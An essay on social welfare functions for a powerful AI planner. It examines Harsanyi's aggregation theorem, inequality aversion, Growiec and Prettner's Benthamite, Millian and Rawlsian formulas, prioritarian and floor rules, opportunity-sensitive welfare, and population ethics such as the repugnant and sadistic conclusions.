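Mill and Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, tried to derive it from premises about risk:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility.
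2. Society also ranks gambles by expected utility.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society. If at least one person prefers the first gamble and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

By the third premise, society's number for a gamble can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. Now toss a coin between two outcomes. By the first premise, each person's expected utility is the average of their utilities in the two outcomes. By the second, society's number must also be the average of its two numbers. A formula that always turns averages into averages can't have any curvature, so it has to be

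$$W = a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + \dots + a_nu_n$$

apart from a constant that makes no difference. Here $u_i$ is person *i*'s utility and $a_i$ is a positive weight.

A curved formula can lead an AI to reject a policy that everyone prefers. Suppose a safe policy gives two people a utility of 4 each, while a risky one tosses a coin to decide which of them gets 10 and which gets 0. Both prefer the risky policy because it gives each of them an expected utility of 5. An AI that favours equality by adding the square roots of final utilities scores the safe policy at 4 and the risky one at about 3.2, so it chooses the safe one.

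A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies this to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposed goal for a very capable AI. The post argues that people who dislike adding utilities should accept it anyway, since any other rule risks a choice that is bad for everyone. In an example from one comment, Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, and Bob values them at 100 and 150. A designer counts Bob's view double on prostate cancer and Alice's double on breast cancer, since those diseases mostly affect men and women respectively. This seemingly reasonable weighting gives the prostate cure a score of 210 and the breast cure 180, although both people prefer the breast cure.

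Another commenter objected that a theorem only moves the disagreement to its premises. That seems right. People's real choices often violate the first premise, and defenders of the post assume that the AI would first work out what its users would want if they were consistent. Someone who cares about equality for its own sake can also reject the third premise, because the risky policy is certain to leave one person with nothing, even though both prefer it beforehand.

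### The missing weights

Even if we accept every premise, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the town, the library has the higher weighted total if Ana and Ben each get a weight of 1, but the pool does if Ben's weight is raised to 10. Both sets of weights satisfy Harsanyi's premises. We can't settle the matter by requiring equal weights, because multiplying Ben's utility by ten and dividing his weight by ten leaves the total unchanged. Equal weights are meaningful only once Ana's and Ben's utilities are on a common scale.

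The weights can hide judgments about whose welfare matters more, as the forum discussion shows. A reader raised the "utility monster", an imaginary being who gets so much more from resources than anyone else that maximizing total utility would give it everything. The author replied that the AI could multiply the monster's utility by a small number. The theorem permits this, but it equally permits an AI to do the same to the utility of an unpopular minority.

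In Harsanyi's second argument, which was meant to treat everyone equally, you choose a society without knowing who you will be, with the same chance of being each person. He thought you would choose the society with the highest average utility. John Rawls later used a similar device and concluded that people would protect the worst-off position. Manski finds it hard to treat either argument as more than an ingenious thought experiment. Harsanyi's argument also still requires comparing different people's welfare, because you have to weigh a chance of being Ana with a library against a chance of being Ben with a pool. Harsanyi thought that enough factual information about people would give such comparisons an objective basis.

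### Is it welfare that we are adding?

Before Hammitt, Sen and John Weymark argued against Harsanyi that choices between gambles need not measure welfare. Suppose Ben's welfare in three outcomes is 0, 1 and 4, but he is cautious and chooses between gambles as if the values were 0, 1 and 2. If everyone's numbers are like his, Harsanyi's sum adds the square roots of people's welfare. It then differs from the utilitarian sum of welfare, because it counts a welfare gain for more when it goes to someone worse off.

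Harsanyi replied that Sen would have planners maximise the same sum and merely refuse to call it welfare, which he called a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves offers a better defence of Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that phrases like "twice as much well-being" had no exact meaning before decision theory, so there was no precise quantity that Harsanyi failed to capture. In her view, he offered a definition and showed what follows from it. She calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup", though she accepts the separate complaint that the theorem does not determine the weights. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that John Broome and Mathias Risse had noticed a feature of expected utility that he and Sen overlooked, but denies that it justifies Harsanyi's reading.

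Greaves's defence has considerable merit for an AI designer. If the premises are right, the AI should maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, whatever we call them. But the objection still applies when the designer picks the weights. To say that a gain for Ana matches a gain for Ben, the designer needs some idea of how large each gain is, and Ana's and Ben's gambles don't provide that.

### Fair chances

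Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967. Suppose Ana and Ben equally need the only dose of a medicine, so giving it to Ana is as good as giving it to Ben. Under expected utility, tossing a coin is just as good as either choice, because its value is the average of two equal numbers. Most people think the coin is better, because it gives both of them a chance.

The usual reply, which Broome developed, is that Diamond left unfairness out of the outcomes. "Ana gets the medicine after a fair toss" is better than "Ana gets it because someone picked her", since the second treats Ben unfairly. Once the outcomes include that unfairness, an expected-utility maximiser can prefer the coin toss. I think this reply works logically but is hard to apply, because an AI would need a number for how bad unfair treatment is.

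A commenter in the forum discussion raised a version with higher stakes. One agent wants 90 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants the same share turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. To leave neither worse off than fighting would, an AI has to prefer a 50-50 coin toss between the two goals to certain paperclips and to certain staples. An expected-utility maximiser that cares only about how the universe ends up can't have that preference. One suggestion is to toss the coin first and then build an AI with the winner's goal. The commenter accepted that this works technically but found it unsatisfying, because the agents have to agree on the coin themselves and the AI never represents what they jointly want.

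### Choosing a common scale

Planners who need an answer have to pick a scale. Cost-benefit analysis uses money and adds up what each person would pay for a policy. At a curvature of 1, this gives the welfare of someone on $100,000 a year ten times the weight of that of someone on $10,000. Manski quotes a review of criminal-justice policy for its admission that acting on such an analysis would move police officers from poor neighbourhoods to wealthy ones.

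Health economists use a scale on which death is 0 and a year in perfect health is 1 for everyone. The body that advises Britain's National Health Service on treatments uses average valuations on this scale, so comparisons between people already guide large public decisions. The scale works because officials have agreed to treat a healthy year as worth the same to everyone, not because they discovered that it is.

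People's utilities can also be rescaled using all outcomes. Equal range sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. Equal variance gives each person's utilities the same variance across the options. A third approach, John Nash's bargaining solution, picks the plan with the largest product of people's gains over what they would get without an agreement. Multiplying one person's utility by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same plan is picked whatever scale is used for each person.

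These methods can disagree even in a tiny case. Suppose Cara and Dev share a plot of land, and their utilities for four uses are as follows:

| | Orchard | Pond | Lawn | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Cara's and Dev's numbers both already range from 0 to 10, so the equal-range method just adds them, and the pond wins with 11 against 10 for the orchard. The equal-variance method first divides each person's numbers by their standard deviation, which is about 4.2 for Cara and 5 for Dev if the four uses count equally. The orchard then wins by 2.38 to 2.24. Cara cares about little except the orchard, so her standard deviation is smaller and the method gives her numbers more weight than Dev's.

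If we drop the car park, which neither of them wants, the equal-variance method picks the pond instead. If the land becomes a car park unless they agree, and they are willing to draw lots, Nash's method gives yet another answer, a lottery in which the orchard has a 4/9 chance and the pond a 5/9 chance.

Each method also has a moral problem. Equal range treats everyone's best outcome as equally good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Daniel Hausman, objects that a person content with cheap food would then count as no better off than someone whom only caviar satisfies. Bargaining favours people who do well without an agreement. When a forum commenter proposed that an AI should leave nobody worse off, another pointed out that this would protect a kidnapper who enjoys keeping a slave. The first commenter replied that people with the power to shut a project down will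 use it if the project harms them. That may well be true, and it is a reason to compromise with powerful people, but it doesn't show how much their welfare is worth.

### What more data would settle

Comparing different people's welfare is hard partly because we don't know enough about brains and behaviour. We can be confident that a broken leg hurts one person more than a mosquito bite hurts another, and learning more should help us judge closer cases. Sen showed that a planner can use comparisons that are only roughly right. For example, we can say that Nero gained less pleasure from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, without knowing exactly how a unit of his welfare compares with a unit of theirs.

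In the town, building the library instead of the pool raises Ana's utility by 2 and lowers Ben's by 1. The library is therefore the better choice as long as one of Ben's units is worth less than two of Ana's. If the evidence puts the value of one of Ben's units between 0.5 and 1.5 of Ana's, the planner can build the library without a more precise estimate. If the evidence only narrows it to between 0.5 and 10, the planner needs more evidence.

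But evidence can narrow that figure only after someone has decided what it measures. It could be intensity of feeling, the number of steps in welfare a person can notice, or each person's distance from their own best outcome. Suppose brain scans showed that Robbins's Brahmin was right that he felt everything ten times as intensely as the untouchable. If utility is logarithmic in consumption, a planner who adds up feeling would give him ten times the other man's consumption. A planner who scales everyone's welfare to the same range would ignore the scans, even if both planners agreed they were accurate.

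## Should welfare depend on total consumption or on who gets it?

Suppose Ana and Ben get the same welfare from the same consumption. A planner still needs a rule for choosing between outcomes when one is better for Ana and another is better for Ben. The table shows three policies, with consumption in thousands of dollars a year. The population is the same under all of them.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Total | Minimum | Sum of logarithms | Sum of utilities at θ = 2 |
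|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 6.80 | 1.889 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 7.38 | 1.950 |
| C | 30 | 55 | 85 | 30 | 7.41 | 1.948 |

A has the largest total, B has the highest minimum, and C has the largest sum of logarithms. Moving from C to B gives Ana 10 more and takes 15 from Ben. With logarithmic utility, Ben's loss is slightly larger than Ana's gain. At a curvature (*θ*) of 2, Ana's gain is larger, so B ranks highest.

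A is best if *θ* is below about 0.42, C if it is between about 0.42 and 1.34, and B if it is higher. C is therefore best at 1.26, the estimate from happiness surveys, while B is slightly better than C at 1.35, the average answer in Drupp's survey of experts.

### Measuring the cost of inequality

A difference of 0.03 in a sum of logarithms is hard for most people to interpret. In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a way to convert such sums back into money. His equally distributed equivalent is the amount that, if everyone had it, would produce the same social welfare as the actual distribution. With logarithmic utility, it is 30 for policy A, 40 for B and 40.6 for C. A planner using this rule would therefore accept a cut in A's total from 100 to any amount above 60, provided Ana and Ben shared the new total equally. At *θ* = 2, the equivalents are 18 for A, 40 for B and 38.8 for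 C.

Atkinson measured inequality as the proportional gap between this figure and average consumption. Under policy A, the average is 50 and the equivalent is 30, so inequality is 40 per cent. Under C it is about 4 per cent. If the planner raises *θ* to 2, A's inequality becomes 64 per cent, although nobody's consumption has changed. Atkinson intended the measure to depend on values. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains that he based it on explicit value judgements, which he assigned to a hypothetical independent judge. Aaberge et al. (2017) credit his article with radically changing how economists think about measuring inequality. They add that Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, which Atkinson discovered only after a journal had accepted his paper.

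The choice of this parameter can also affect what an ordinary AI assistant does. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, studied how many questions an assistant should ask before it guesses the rest of a user's preferences. They used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and assumed that each question reduced the user's utility by 0.3 times the amount a correct guess added. Asking four questions maximised the plain sum of utilities. When the inequality aversion parameter, which plays the same role as *θ*, was raised to 5, it was best to ask nine questions, and at 10 it was best to ask about all ten kinds. This is because after only a few questions, the assistant serves people with common tastes well but often guesses wrongly for everyone else.

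### The representative person

Many economic models avoid questions of distribution by having only one consumer, a "representative" person whose choices stand in for everyone's. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains how economists came to rely on this device. They wanted to model the whole economy from individuals who do as well as they can within their budgets, and they wanted each model to have a single stable equilibrium so that they could predict what a policy would change. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Gérard Debreu and Rolf Mantel showed that well-behaved consumers do not guarantee such an equilibrium. Demand across the economy can take almost any form, apart from a few basic properties such as total spending matching total budgets. Economists could get around the problem by assuming that the whole economy behaves like one consumer.

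This assumption predicts purchases correctly if everyone has the same tastes and divides every budget in the same proportions. For example, if Ana and Ben each spend a fifth of every dollar on food, moving $1,000 from one to the other leaves food sales unchanged, so total income is enough to predict food sales. The assumption also works when people's tastes differ, provided that each person divides every budget in fixed proportions and everyone's share of total income stays the same when prices change. Kirman thinks few economists would consider such conditions plausible.

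Even when the conditions hold, the representative can predict total purchases correctly and still misjudge welfare. The $1,000 transfer leaves food sales unchanged even if it takes the last money Ana has. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative's choices exactly match the combined choices of two people, but of two situations, the representative prefers the one that both people like less. This can happen because economists construct the representative to reproduce total purchases, which doesn't guarantee that it ranks outcomes as real people do.

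Even predictions based on a representative agent can fail when a policy changes who has what. Kirman cites a study of rules on how much investors may borrow to buy shares. The rules affected only some investors, so using a representative investor constructed before the change led to misleading predictions about its effects.

Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, proved that the utility of average consumption equals the average of people's utilities, however they divide the consumption, only if utility is a straight line, so that every extra dollar adds the same welfare for everyone. If utility is logarithmic instead, Policy A's average consumption of 50 has a utility of 3.91, but the average of Ana's and Ben's utilities is 3.40. The difference is the welfare lost to inequality, which a planner who looks only at average consumption misses.

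Differences in *θ* between people create a further problem. Jackson and Yariv show that the sum of their utilities then has no fixed curvature, even if they all consume the same amount. Suppose Ana's *θ* is 1, Ben's is 2, and a planner adds their utilities. The curvature of the sum is 1.5 when both consume today's average, but about 1.001 when both consume a thousand times as much. By then Ben's utility has almost reached its ceiling, so nearly all further gains in the sum come from Ana's. After very fast growth, a planner who adds up everyone's utility would therefore act almost as if everyone had the lowest *θ* in the population.

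Even when utility is curved, a planner can sometimes rank policies by total consumption. This works, for example, when everyone has the same *θ* and always gets the same share of the total, or when the planner can divide consumption freely and always chooses the best division. A powerful AI might well be able to divide consumption freely, but it would choose the best division only if its goal gave it a reason to care about how consumption is divided.

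### Testing Growiec and Prettner's formula

Growiec and Prettner name their three social welfare functions after Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and John Rawls. The functions are shown below without the terms for discounting and survival. *N* is the number of people, and *C* is their total consumption.

| Case | What the AI is supposed to maximise | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Benthamite | Everyone's utility, added up | $N\,u(C)$ |
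| Millian | Average utility | $u(C)$ |
| Rawlsian | The utility of the worst-off person | $u(\min\{c_1,\dots,c_N\})$ |

When the population *N* is fixed, the Benthamite and Millian formulas rank policies identically, and Growiec and Prettner describe the Millian and Rawlsian cases as polar opposites. In their account, a Millian AI would ignore how consumption is divided among people, while a Rawlsian AI would redistribute it until everyone had the same amount.

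This is true of the formulas, but the Millian formula doesn't measure average utility. $u(C)$ is the utility that one person would get from consuming everything. Average utility is

$$\frac{u(c_1) + u(c_2) + \dots + u(c_N)}{N}$$

With logarithmic utility, $u(C)$ is 4.61 for policy A, 4.38 for policy B and 4.44 for policy C, so policy A ranks highest. Average utility is 3.40, 3.69 and 3.70, so policy C ranks highest by that measure. Raising *θ* leaves policy A first by $u(C)$, because $u(C)$ always increases with total consumption and policy A has the largest total.

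The way consumption is divided would matter to an AI that maximised average utility. Suppose it could split $100 between Ana and Ben at no cost, and both had the same utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. Whenever Ana had less than Ben, moving a dollar from him to her would add more utility than it removed, so the AI would give them $50 each. A Rawlsian AI would do the same. Under these assumptions, Mill and Rawls agree on how to divide a given total. They differ in the paper because it puts total consumption inside *u*.

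With a fixed population, the power to redistribute freely removes the disagreement between Mill's and Rawls's rules, although Growiec and Prettner expect it to make the outcomes differ more. The two rules disagree when equality reduces the total, as it does in policies B and C. A major reason redistribution can reduce the total today is that taxes and benefits can lead people to work and invest less. Full automation would remove much of this effect, because the economy would no longer depend on people's work.

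The shortcut is harmless in the standard growth model, where everyone consumes the same amount and economists put consumption per person inside *u*. Using it in instructions for an AI would be a serious mistake, because an AI maximising $u(C)$ would give all the consumption to Ben if that slightly reduced delivery costs.

The paper combines the three cases in a more general formula:

$$N^{\nu}\,u\left(\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^{\mu}\right]^{1/\mu}\right)$$

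Here *ν* controls how much the number of people counts, and *μ* controls how much inequality reduces welfare. At *μ* = 1, the expression in brackets is total consumption. As *μ* falls, the people who consume least have more influence on the result, and as *μ* goes to minus infinity, only the lowest consumption matters. Growiec and Prettner's Benthamite case has both parameters equal to 1, the Millian case has *μ* = 1 and *ν* = 0, and the Rawlsian case has *ν* = 0 and *μ* going to minus infinity.

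For a fixed population, any *μ* below 1 except 0 ranks outcomes in the same order as a sum of utilities with curvature *θ* = 1 − *μ*. At *μ* = −1, for example, the expression gives 9 for policy A, 20 for B and 19.4 for C, the same order as at *θ* = 2. To get average utility, a designer should therefore set *μ* to 1 − *θ*, instead of 1 as in the paper.

The paper's formula also has a sum inside the brackets where it needs an average. When *μ* = −1, it gives a consumption of 20 for two people who have 40 each, and it breaks down at *μ* = 0, which should be the logarithmic case. Dividing the sum by *N* fixes both problems and turns the expression into Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent.

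This correction makes the formula quite useful, because a planner can set aversion to inequality with *μ* and use *θ* only for risk and time. But someone has to choose *μ*, and the studies of risk and saving don't measure it. Experiments in which people divide things among others are more relevant, though they only show which rule people choose.

### Adding up welfare

The main argument for adding up utilities is impartiality, since a unit of welfare counts the same whoever gets it. If each extra dollar adds less utility the more money someone has, adding already favours giving money to poor people. Harsanyi's theorem also supports adding, if we accept its premises about risk.

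However, enough small gains can outweigh any loss. With logarithmic utility, halving someone's consumption lowers her welfare by 0.69 units, however poor she already was. Raising someone else's consumption by 1 per cent adds about 0.01. An AI that adds up welfare would therefore halve one person's consumption to give 70 others 1 per cent more each, even if those 70 were rich.

People who are worse off for reasons other than money may also do badly when a planner maximises total welfare. Suppose Ben has an illness that halves the welfare he gets from anything he buys, so that his utility is half the logarithm of his consumption. A planner with 90 to share would then give Ana 60 and Ben 30. Ben's illness would leave him worse off even with equal shares, and this division widens the gap. Amartya Sen used a case like this against utilitarianism in 1973. A utilitarian can reply that the planner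 should buy treatment for Ben first, but that only helps if a treatment exists.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Prioritarianism responds to these objections by giving extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. *Social Welfare Functions*, a page of an AI safety textbook, contrasts it with utilitarianism and suggests that AI systems could use social welfare functions to support their decisions. A prioritarian planner applies a second curved function *g* to each person's utility before adding:

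$$W = g(u(c_1)) + g(u(c_2)) + \dots + g(u(c_N))$$

The curvature of *u* describes a person's own welfare, and the curvature of *g* expresses a moral view about how much gains in that welfare matter. Data on which divisions a planner chooses can't always separate the two. If *u* is the logarithm and $g(u) = -e^{-u}$, each term is $-1/c$, which gives the same ranking as adding up welfare with *θ* = 2. One planner may believe that the value of extra money falls quickly as people get richer, and another that it falls slowly but that poor people's welfare matters more. They would still agree about every division of consumption whenever the results are certain.

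The prioritarian planner may reject a risk that the person affected would choose to take. Suppose Ana can either have 40 for certain or toss a coin for 20 or 90. With logarithmic utility, she prefers the coin toss, which is as good for her as a certain 42.4. The planner considers it only as good as a certain 32.7 and would refuse it on her behalf. Nobody else is affected, so it is hard to see why Ana shouldn't decide.

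A prioritarian can avoid this result by giving extra weight to people with poor prospects rather than to people with poor outcomes. But then a lottery that is certain to ruin someone counts as perfectly equal, as long as everyone had the same chance of losing.

### The worst-off person

The minimum rule gives complete priority to the worst-off person. One argument for it is that this person usually has the strongest complaint. If an AI chose policy A, Ana could object that B would have given her four times as much and still left Ben with as much as anyone else. Ben could object that he would lose 50 under B, but he would be asking to keep that money while Ana lived on 10.

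Rawls's own proposal differs from the formula that bears his name. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he compared designs for a society's main institutions by what the least advantaged group could expect over their lives, measured in "primary goods" such as income, wealth, powers and opportunities. He put equal basic liberties first, and did not allow a society to trade them for higher incomes. If an AI raised the lowest level of consumption by abolishing elections, welfare would rise under Growiec and Prettner's Rawlsian formula, but Rawls would have rejected the change.

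The main objection to the minimum rule is that it ignores how much everyone else loses when the worst-off person gains a little. It ranks an outcome in which Ana and Ben have 11 each above policy A, which gives them 10 and 90. In an economy of millions of people, an AI following this rule might spend most of the output on slightly improving one very sick person's life.

Park and colleagues found a related problem in the theoretical model behind their sushi test, where answering a question lowers a user's utility by as much as a correct guess raises it. Some users have such unusual tastes that the assistant wrongly guesses every preference it hasn't asked about. Each extra question spares such a user one wrong guess, but the effort of answering cancels the gain, so her utility is zero however many questions the assistant asks. If only the worst-off user counts, asking questions brings no benefit.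 As inequality aversion grows without limit, the best number of questions therefore falls to zero, even if questions would help many other users.

### A guaranteed floor

A less extreme rule guarantees everyone a decent minimum and adds up welfare above it. People who support such a minimum often care more about poverty than about the gap between the comfortable and the rich. People may also find it easier to agree that nobody should starve than to agree on a value of *μ*.

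*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) describes one precise version of this rule. It scores an outcome by the worst-off person's welfare if that person is at or below the floor, and by average welfare if everyone is above it. If, for simplicity, we apply the rule directly to consumption with a floor of 25, policy A scores 10, B scores 40 and C scores 42.5, so C ranks first. If the floor is 35, Ana is below it under C, so C scores 30 and B ranks first.

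Any exact floor is hard to justify, and small changes in consumption near it have large effects on the score. With the floor at 25, an outcome in which Ana has 25 and Ben has 100 scores 25, but raising Ana's consumption to 26 raises the score to 63. An AI using this rule would give up a great deal to get her just over the floor. After that, it would value a dollar for her no more than a dollar for Ben. A designer could smooth the transition, but would then have to decide how quickly Ana's priority should fade as her consumption rises.

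The consumption floor also has to apply to each person. Growiec and Prettner assume in their calculations that humanity's consumption stays above a level they interpret as subsistence. That works for a representative person, but total consumption can be far above subsistence while some people starve.

### When the stakes change

With a fixed *μ*, or a fixed *θ* and plain addition, multiplying everyone's consumption by a thousand doesn't change how a planner ranks policies, so the best proportional division is the same in a rich society as in a poor one. Under the rule with a floor, scaling can change the ranking. If every figure in the three policies were ten times as large, Ana would have 100 under policy A, which is above the floor of 25, and the planner would choose A because it has the largest total.

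Echenique and colleagues retell a story from Kolm about the French strikes of May 1968, which ended with a 13 per cent pay rise for everyone. Labourers who earned 80 pounds a month got about 10 more, while executives who earned 800 got about 100 more. Relative pay did not change, but the radical students thought inequality had increased a great deal.

The opposite view, that inequality matters less as people become richer, is also plausible. Echenique and colleagues suggest that two incomes of $50,000 may be better than incomes of $95,000 and $25,000, even though the total is $20,000 lower, because nobody is close to poverty. But if all the incomes double, we might prefer $190,000 and $50,000 to two incomes of $100,000. Echenique and colleagues cite evidence from Joan Costa-Font and Frank Cowell that people's aversion to inequality falls as their income rises.

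Hospitals seem to follow the opposite pattern. They normally treat the sickest patients first, but in an emergency they may give priority to those most likely to survive. New York's 2015 guidelines for a flu pandemic, for example, made saving the most lives the main goal when ventilators were scarce. Echenique and colleagues therefore study rules that move towards maximising the average as social welfare falls and towards protecting the worst-off as it rises, as well as rules that do the reverse.

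Simply switching rules at a threshold can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a ventilator doubles a patient's chance of survival, from 10 to 20 per cent for a frail patient and from 50 to 100 per cent for a strong one. A hospital has one ventilator and one patient of each kind. It maximises the average chance of survival in a crisis and the lowest chance in normal times, and it defines a crisis as welfare below 40 per cent. Under the crisis rule, the strong patient gets the ventilator and the average chance is 55 per cent, so there is no crisis. Under the normal rule, the frail patient gets it and the lowest chance is 20 per cent, so there is a crisis.

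Echenique and colleagues solve this by requiring the welfare level that selects the rule to equal the level that the rule produces. In their simplest version, social welfare *v* satisfies

$$v = (1-v)\times\text{average} + v\times\text{minimum}$$

Solving for *v* gives 0.38 if the strong patient gets the ventilator and 0.30 if the frail one does, so the rule favours the strong patient. In a large hospital where half the patients are frail, strong patients come first under the same rule if there are ventilators for 60 per cent of all patients, but frail patients come first if there are ventilators for 90 per cent.

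The hospital example gives only weak support for inequality aversion that rises with welfare. A planner who always put 70 per cent of the weight on average survival and 30 per cent on the worst-off patient would make the same choices in both versions of the large hospital. The number of ventilators changes how much average survival falls when the planner helps frail patients, which can change the decision even if the planner's values stay fixed. The income example is harder to explain this way, because all the amounts double, so the trade-off stays proportionally the same.

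If aversion to inequality rises with welfare, an AI managing a fast-growing economy should insist on more equal shares as people become richer. If it falls, the AI could accept large gaps once nobody is poor. Echenique and colleagues show which assumptions lead to each kind of rule, but someone still has to choose between them.

### Desert and opportunity

All of these rules depend only on how much each person has, but many people also care about how each person got it. They may think policy A is fair if Ben earned his 90 by working long hours while Ana chose to work very little. Rules based on desert reward people for their effort or contribution.

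The usual objection to rewarding talent and effort is that both depend partly on luck. People don't choose their talents, and their willingness to work hard may come from their upbringing. Under full automation, people would also contribute little or nothing to production, so a rule that rewarded contribution might give almost everything to those who own the machines, including people who inherited them.

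Equality of opportunity is a compromise. It accepts inequality that results from effort or informed choice but objects to inequality that results from circumstances people can't control, such as their parents' income. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, turn this idea into a social welfare function. They divide people into groups by circumstance and calculate the expected utility $U_s$ of being born into each group *s*, using the logarithm of income. Writing $q_s$ for the group's share of the population and *κ* for aversion to unequal opportunity, their function is

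$$W = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\left(\sum_s q_s\,e^{-\kappa U_s}\right)$$

As *κ* rises, groups with poor prospects count for more. In the paper's example, 20 per cent of people have rich parents and 80 per cent have poor parents, and everyone earns either $1 or $2. Children of rich parents have a 90 per cent chance of earning $2, while children of poor parents have a 40 per cent chance, so half the population earns $2. In a second society, everyone has a 50 per cent chance of earning $2, whoever their parents are. The overall distribution of income is the same, so a planner who adds up logarithmic utilities rates both societies as equivalent to everyone having $1.41. As *κ* grows, the value of the first society falls towards $1.32, the equivalent for children of poor parents.

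Wienand and colleagues applied the function to people born in the United States between the 1940s and the 1980s, and to American regions. As a proxy for unequal opportunity, they used how strongly parents' incomes predicted their children's incomes. By this measure, opportunity fell substantially between people born in the 1950s and people born in the 1960s, but social welfare did not fall correspondingly with a low, plausible value of *κ*. They could rank few pairs of generations or regions without first choosing a value of *κ*, even when they considered only a small part of its possible range.

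Anyone using such a function also has to decide which circumstances count. If the list includes only parents' income, the function treats differences caused by a disability as if they came from effort. If it includes everything that shapes a person's choices, little counts as effort. The function's only protection for people who had good opportunities but ended up with nothing is the extra value that logarithmic utility gives to low incomes.

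In a fully automated economy, few people could raise their incomes by working harder. Most differences in income would come from inheritance, earlier ownership of machines, or what the AI decided to give people. So a planner who objected to unequal opportunity would object to most income inequality, and would make many of the same choices as a planner who cared about equality for its own sake.

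## Does a larger population count as more welfare, and whose welfare counts?

The rules for sharing consumption compare outcomes in which the same people exist. A powerful AI could also influence how many people exist, for example by making children cheap to raise or by making it hard to have any. Total and average welfare rank outcomes identically when the population is fixed, but an AI that can change the population would act very differently depending on which one it maximized.

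### Three ways to count people

On the total view, an outcome is better if the sum of everyone's welfare is higher, and on the average view, if welfare per person is higher. The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding, so a new person improves the world only if her welfare is above that level. If the critical level is zero, this is the same as the total view.

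The table applies the three views to two worlds. World A has 10 billion people with a welfare of 10 each, and world Z has 200 billion people with a welfare of 1 each. A life with a welfare of zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| View | Score of A | Score of Z | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 billion | 200 billion | Z |
| Average | 10 | 1 | A |
| Critical level of 2 | 80 billion | −200 billion | A |

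Most people accept some trade-off between the number of people and their quality of life. *Population Ethics*, a page from an online introduction to utilitarianism, points out that almost everyone would prefer our world of about 8 billion people to a world with a single person who is slightly better off than our average. The average view implies that the single-person world is better. But many people also think the total view goes too far in implying that Z is better than A.

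### The repugnant conclusion

The philosopher Derek Parfit called this result the repugnant conclusion in 1984. In his version, for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out an argument that reaches the same conclusion without assuming the total view. To illustrate with numbers, suppose world A has 10 billion people with a welfare of 10 each, and we add 10 billion people with a welfare of 2 each, without affecting anyone already there. This doesn't seem to make the world worse, since the new people have lives worth living and nobody loses. Now suppose the same 20 billion people all have 6.5 instead. That seems better, because welfare is equal and the average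 has risen from 6 to 6.5. So 20 billion people at 6.5 are better than 10 billion at 10. Repeating the two steps enough times leads to the conclusion that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than world A.

To reject the argument's conclusion, someone has to deny that adding good lives is harmless, that the more equal world is better, or that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next. They could also say that populations of different sizes sometimes can't be compared. That might be true, but an AI that has to choose between two such populations would still need a way to decide.

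The total view also has a worse implication, which Arrhenius (2011) calls the very repugnant conclusion in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*. A world with 10 billion people in agony, at a welfare of −10 each, and 250 billion people at a welfare of 1 has a total welfare of 150 billion, so it is better than A on the total view. This would still be true with more agony, as long as there were enough extra people with slightly good lives. Arrhenius notes that someone could accept the repugnant conclusion and reject this one by giving suffering more weight than happiness.

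### What goes wrong with averaging

Averaging does not rank Z above A, but it can rank adding people with bad lives above adding people with good ones. Imagine ten people with a welfare of 10 each. If one person with a welfare of −5 joins them, the average falls to 8.6. If ten people with a welfare of 1 join them instead, it falls to 5.5. On the average view, it is therefore better to create one person who suffers than ten people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion.

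The critical-level view has the same problem. With a critical level of 2, adding 100 people at welfare level 1 lowers the score by 100, while adding 10 people at −5 lowers it by only 70.

*The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two ‘Despotic’ Conclusions in Population Ethics* argues that the sadistic conclusion may be a less serious threat to the critical-level view than it appears. A commenter on the forum post *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources* offers one reason. People already accept burdens to avoid having children they couldn't care for well, such as paying for contraception or having surgery. If adding a mediocre life can be bad, it might be worth accepting something else bad to prevent it. But the people in these examples bear the burdens themselves, usually by choice, while in the sadistic conclusion the burden falls on someone who exists only to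 suffer it.

Averaging can also favour getting rid of people. If three people have a welfare of 10, 10 and 4, the average rises from 8 to 10 when the third one dies, even though her life was worth living. Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI following their Millian rule would prefer a small population, and that its methods could range from birth control to "outright killing". Their rule can favour killing because it averages only over the people alive at each moment. If the AI averaged over the whole lives of everyone who ever lives, killing someone would usually lower the average, because the victim would still be counted, with a shorter and probably worse life.

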